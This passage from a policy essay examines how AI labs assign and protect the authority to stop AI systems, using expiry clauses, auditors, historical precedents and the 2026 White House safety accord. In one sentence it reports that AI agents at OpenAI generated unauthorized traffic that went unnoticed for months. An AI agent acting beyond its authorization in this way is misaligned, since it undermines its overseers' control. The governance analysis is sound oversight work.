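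The study would also have to be large. If researchers followed 100 organizations for two years and saw seven moves, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.4% to 7% a year. If they followed 400 organizations for five years, a true rate of 3.4% a year would produce about 68 moves, and the estimate would usually fall between 2.6% and 4.2%.

For US departments, an official inventory could serve the same purpose with little extra work, because agencies already publish yearly lists of how they use AI. The budget office could require each entry to name the official who can switch the system off and the official who can reverse that decision, and to state whether either of them also runs the system. Agencies could add the number of stops, waivers and reversals during the year. Comparing the lists across years would show when authority moved and whether it covered a growing or shrinking share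 of the systems in use.

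## When to act before arrangements harden

Collecting enough data for a good estimate of how often organizations reassign responsibility for AI risk would take about five years. Companies and governments have to assign that responsibility sooner. They know little now about which arrangement works, but if they wait, the existing one may become hard to change.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's cases was lead in petrol. Carmakers designed engines that needed it and refiners built plants around it, so removing it decades later cost far more than leaving it out at the start would have.

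Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily correct and to look hard for early signs of a mistake. He did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma.

The first half of the dilemma clearly applies to safety authority. A laboratory with thirty employees could give someone a stop right in an afternoon, but nobody there could say which activities would need stopping in ten years. The second half is less certain, because no study has compared how hard it is to move a stop right in an organization's first year and in its tenth.

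### A worked example

Suppose a company can move its stop right to a new holder now at a cost of 1, but knows so little that there is a 40% chance it will have to redo the work later. If it waits, it learns more, and that chance falls to 10%. In this illustrative example, the choice between acting now and waiting depends heavily on how much a later change would cost.

| Cost of each later change | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting |
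|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6 | 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.4 |
| 1 | 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 | 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1 |
| 1.5 if the company acts now and plans a review, otherwise 4 | 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.6 | 4.4 |

If change becomes four times as expensive, the company should act now despite the good chance of getting it wrong. If the cost stays the same, it should wait. The two options are equal when a later change costs about 1.43 times as much as one today (1 / (1 + 0.1 − 0.4)), so arrangements don't have to harden very much for acting now to be the better choice.

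In the third case, the company sets a date for reconsidering the arrangement and avoids building budgets and contracts around it until then. A company that waits could also try to keep its existing arrangement easy to change. If that worked equally well, waiting would cost 1.65, and the two options would be almost as good as each other.

The table leaves out any harm during the wait. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an accident that costs 10 and that a well-placed stop right would prevent. The expected harm is 0.5 a year. If the cost of change stays at 1, waiting a year costs 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6. Acting now also leaves some harm, because the first attempt is wrong 40% of the time. If a wrong arrangement prevents nothing, 40% of the expected harm remains, and acting now costs 1.4 + 0.2 = 1.6. This much danger therefore cancels the advantage of waiting, and any more favors acting now.

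But the company may not bear all of that harm. If four fifths of it falls on outsiders, the company's own expected cost is about 1.44 for acting and 1.2 for waiting, so it will prefer to wait even though the expected cost to society is the same either way. An executive who would lose the stop right has a further reason to delay. And if past decisions attract later ones, as in the Pólya urn, each release the chief executive approves during the wait makes the eventual change a little more expensive.

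### Protecting a mistake or exposing a success

One objection to acting early is that protection preserves bad arrangements as effectively as good ones. If bank regulators are right that security officers should not report to technology chiefs, federal law has protected a poor choice at US agencies for more than twenty years.

But an arrangement that is easy to correct is also easy to weaken. Anthropic was able to drop its commitment to pause, and xAI to replace "would" with "may", because neither company needed anyone else's consent to rewrite its rules.

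The worked example gives a rough idea of how to weigh these dangers. A planned review reduces the expected loss from acting now by 1, from 2.6 to 1.6. Suppose that the first arrangement is good 60% of the time, that removing a good one means a loss of 5, and that opponents have a probability *x* of using the review to remove it. The review then adds an expected loss of 0.6 × 5 × *x*, or 3*x*, so it is worth having only if *x* is below one third. That probability could easily be higher at a company where the safety staff have few allies among senior executives.

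The choice between a review date and an expiry clause also matters. An arrangement with a review date continues unless someone changes it, but one with an expiry clause ends unless someone renews it, so its opponents can end it by delaying the renewal.

This suggests using expiry clauses for permissions to take a risk, and review dates for the powers of people who might object. Expiry clauses would have helped NASA's shuttle program, which had accumulated thousands of waivers for critical components by 2003. If every waiver had lapsed after two years, managers would have had to justify it again or fix the component. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI agents, which often keep running after the person who set them up has changed jobs. Each agent would have a named owner and would stop on a set date unless someone renewed it.

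### What happened to laws with expiry dates

Evidence on whether expiry clauses work is thin. Boin and colleagues found that the clauses had no clear effect on how long New Deal organizations survived. Judging by some better-known US laws, this may be because legislators renew certain laws almost by habit and let others expire for reasons that have little to do with how well they work.

In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. It was supposed to last ten years, while the industry was young. Congress kept renewing it, most recently in 2024 for another forty years, but the expiry dates gave Congress regular chances to revise the law. In 1975, for example, it began shifting the government's share of accident coverage to reactor operators.

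The Patriot Act of 2001 followed a similar course at first. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020.

The law on independent counsels is a closer parallel to safety authority, because it created investigators who could pursue senior officials and whom the administration could not dismiss at will. Congress passed it in 1978, after Watergate, with an expiry date. It lapsed in 1992, when many Republicans resented the investigation of the Iran-Contra affair. Congress revived it in 1994 but let it lapse for good in 1999, by which time many Democrats resented the investigation of President Clinton. Critics in both parties thought the counsels had too little restraint, so ending the law may have been right, but its opponents did not have to win a vote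 to abolish it. An objector whose powers expire every few years must win support again each time, including from people the objector has embarrassed.

States have tried expiry clauses on a larger scale. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law, under which agencies close unless legislators renew them. About three dozen states had such a law by the early 1980s, but by 1990 about a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time and rarely ended an important agency.

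Expiry dates may be most useful as openings for reforms that would otherwise get little attention. The 2007 drug safety reforms passed because Congress had to renew an expiring law on company fees. An AI company could create similar openings by setting end dates for its contracts with outside evaluators, provided the evaluators keep their access during negotiations.

### Terms, budgets and enforcers

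Expiry and review dates determine when people reconsider an arrangement. Fixed terms, separate budgets and outside enforcement are meant to protect it in between.

A fixed term helps an objector only if it outlasts the dispute and someone other than their opponent decides whether to renew it. The director of Naval Reactors has both protections, while OpenAI's safety advisers have neither. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent body to judge laboratories' governance. Its members would serve three-year terms, and only the other members could remove someone. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision on dismissals limits the restrictions Congress can impose on a president, but doesn't prevent a company from promising such protections by contract.

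The same proposal includes a pooled budget funded by laboratories and investors. No contributor could provide more than 20% of it, and the body would have two years of funding before it published a judgment. This would make it harder for one unhappy laboratory to cut off the body's funding, although a few large ones could still do so together.

An evaluator's independence depends on more than money, as METR's recent work at Anthropic illustrates. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. Anthropic still controlled publication, because it could redact any information that was not already public. In return, METR negotiated a useful right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

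| Tool | What happens if nobody acts | Evidence that it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review date | The arrangement continues | Weak, with little direct data | Nobody has to act on the findings |
| Expiry clause | The arrangement ends | Mixed, with both habitual renewals and politically driven lapses | Opponents win by delaying |
| Fixed term | The holder stays until the end of the term | Weak for US agencies in general, stronger at Naval Reactors | The people under review control renewal |
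| Separate budget | The office keeps its staff | Moderate, mainly from NASA's two reforms | The company still controls access or publication |
| Outside enforcement | The enforcer keeps its power to act | Moderate, from the Navy, NASA and Boeing | The enforcer gives authority away, as the FAA did |

The tools work better together. An outside enforcer can defend a fixed term or a budget that the company would rather ignore, and a review date gives the enforcer a reason to check. Outside enforcement takes the longest to arrange, so a company that wants to move quickly will usually have to start with a weaker tool.

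### Fifty older ways of saying no

In *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues look for a first step small enough for one laboratory to take alone. The laboratory would publish its answers to three questions:

- Who inside the organization can stop a system, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
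- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

Each answer would have to include a named person, a date, a number that others could measure, and either an example of a stop that somebody had used or tested or a statement that there had been none. Later, a contract would give an outsider the power to stop certain activities, and a law would follow. The stops could take effect only once a set number of laboratories had signed, so the first to sign would not have to slow down alone.

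This sequence is a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma. Publishing who holds each power is easy, and a laboratory can correct the answer next year. But the first step does not change who holds any power, and most of the difficulty is in the contract. A laboratory might publish its answers, receive praise for openness and never take the second step.

To show that such steps have worked elsewhere, Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older mechanisms in an appendix, from the Roman tribunes' veto to the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. They tag each one by the part of their argument it illustrates. Fourteen concern people inside an organization who can say no, thirteen concern outside checks, and ten concern the pace of checking. Five illustrate why answers should be public, and the remaining eight illustrate the argument as a whole. The researchers conclude that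 almost every mechanism began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others.

The coding doesn't support that conclusion, because it doesn't record who started a mechanism, whether others had to agree, how long it lasted or whether it worked. Some entries look like counterexamples. The 1987 missile inspections required a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, and an international committee negotiated bank capital rules. Other entries are stories, such as Ulysses tied to the mast, or failures, such as the 737 MAX.

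The selection of examples is also a problem. The authors chose examples that fit their argument and tagged them themselves, and mechanisms that disappeared unnoticed were unlikely to make the list. The authors acknowledge that the examples are illustrative and that the list does not show whether any mechanism is effective. They also disclose that three of the four work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

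One entry does bear on how long authority lasts. From 1587, the Catholic Church had an official, popularly known as the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. Pope John Paul II stripped the office of its power in 1983 and went on to canonize more saints than any pope before him. Rosenbacke and colleagues attribute the increase to the removal of an objector, but the pope may equally have wanted more saints and changed the procedure to get them. Either way, the office had lasted almost four centuries, and the pope it was supposed to restrain took away its power with one decision.

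To turn a list like this into real evidence on timing, researchers would need to add the year each mechanism began, what prompted it, whose consent it required and when it first lost power. They would also need to look for mechanisms that people tried and abandoned.

### Why five years may be long enough

Decades are a natural measure for a navy or a nuclear regulator. For AI, a much shorter period might contain the most important decisions.

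METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

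The estimate depends partly on how one measures progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion. But METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

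Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if each acceleration feeds the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better successors, less than a year away, but adds that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. Both forecasts extrapolate from a short trend that could easily change. Even a company that thinks one year is unlikely, though, can see that five years could be enough for either development.

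This changes how long an allocation must last to count as durable. At a reallocation rate of 10% a year, few first allocations last two decades, but 59% last five years and 81% last two years. So an arrangement that would look short-lived in a history of the Navy could still be in place for every decision about whether to let AI systems run most of a laboratory's research.

A recent disagreement about Anthropic's safety policy shows how soon it can matter who controls decisions about AI risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. The policy also defines a point of dramatic acceleration, when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI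 contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might be about to reach this point. Cotra thought it already had, and on 10 November Anthropic said that it had, based on what it expected from future models. The dispute lasted only weeks, but whoever makes that judgment has some control over when any stricter precautions begin.

Reviews also need to happen more often. If progress has doubled in speed, a company that held annual reviews would now need one every six months to cover the same amount of change. At METR's higher figure of three times the old rate, it would need one every four months. It might be better to tie reviews to events, with one before each large training run and one whenever AI agents receive new powers inside the company.

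Even a company with full access to its own systems can be slow to recognize a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorized traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but that nobody grasped its significance until an audit in July. They use "review debt" to mean questions about one generation of models that remain unanswered when the company trains or deploys the next. They suggest that laboratories publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A widening gap between the two would be a warning, though the comparison could not show that a model was safe, since a long review can still be a bad one.

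Fast progress strengthens one argument for waiting, because early arrangements go out of date sooner. In September, US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological advances had helped make a House task force's earlier ideas on AI obsolete, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In the worked example, suppose the chance of having to redo an early choice rises from 40% to 70%. If waiting still lowered it to 10%, acting early would be worthwhile only if a later change cost more than 2.5 times as much.

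But organizations probably learn less by waiting when a field changes this quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If waiting a year lowered the chance of having to redo the work only from 70% to 50%, acting early would be better once a later change took more than 1.25 times the effort of an early one. The best response to rapid change is therefore probably to act early and expect to revise.

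Organizations do not necessarily speed up when their technology does. NASA took three years after *Columbia* to settle on a system of technical authority. If AI progress doubled its earlier pace, the same three years would bring six years' worth of progress. A laboratory that waits for a clear need before it starts moving authority could finish after the decisions that created the need have already been made.

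### Openings in the winter of 2026–2027

Several AI companies are now making choices they could still change easily. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

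The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
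| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to hold a compliance review by an independent board committee |

All of this is voluntary. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The wording on board committees is especially loose, as the companies "will aim" to have one meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start".

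Most of the accord concerns the power to see evidence. It gives nobody the right to stop a model, and nothing announced so far prevents a company from choosing and dismissing its own auditor. In this respect it resembles NASA's 1986 reform of its safety offices. The board committees could matter more. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have had little or no board oversight devoted to AI risk, and a committee that has to make sure problems are fixed could claim further powers after an accident. At Meta, though, Mark Zuckerberg could still replace the committee's members.

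Other rules on internal responsibility are stronger in some ways, though none of them specifies who should hold a stop right.

| Rule | Legal force | Internal responsibility | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 2026 | Voluntary | Internal team, external auditor and board committee | Not assigned |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Named levels of the company oversee, own, monitor and provide assurance on severe risks | Company promises not to proceed if risks are unacceptable, but chooses who decides |
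| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Large developers publish their internal governance practices and review them yearly | Not assigned |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Binding | A similar published framework, with a state office to oversee it | Not assigned |

The European code has the most detailed provisions. A company can satisfy them by giving oversight to a board committee and making at least one senior executive responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management. That executive should not also run research or product development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is also its chief science officer, so the company would need to give the risk role to someone else or show that a different arrangement works as well. Signatories must also give the people responsible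 for risk enough staff, money and information, and reassess their frameworks at least once a year. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the underlying law.

California's law relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer that makes a significant change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A company can still weaken its own rules, but it is harder to do so quietly. The law also protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger, and it requires an anonymous channel for reports, which must reach directors and officers.

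*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House task force gave itself 120 days from 15 October to settle how the government should handle AI. That period ends on about 12 February 2027. The task force did not discuss new laws at its first meeting, but it commissioned a report that will cover "model control and accountability", and the accord itself allows for later legislation. If Congress or the administration turns the accord into law, it will probably start from whatever the companies are doing by then. The voluntary version therefore matters more than its legal status suggests, and the companies have a reason to choose arrangements they could live with for a long time.

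OpenAI is still revising its safety framework, and Altman has said the company will delay its stock market listing until it can "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic is closer to listing. It could make the Long-Term Benefit Trust's powers harder to amend before new shareholders arrive, but the trust is untested, and protecting it could make a mistake harder to correct. Anthropic might do better to protect the trustees' access to information and their right to appoint directors, and to set a date for reviewing the rest.

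The auditors' contracts are probably the easiest place to act, because companies are drafting them this month. A company could let only its independent board committee end the contract early, have the auditor report directly to that committee, and include models that it uses only internally. It could also give the auditor the right that METR obtained at Anthropic to disclose whether redactions affected its conclusions. None of these clauses would give the auditor the right to order a stop, but they would make it harder to dismiss the auditor for finding a reason to stop. Each would be much easier to write into a first contract than to demand after a dispute.
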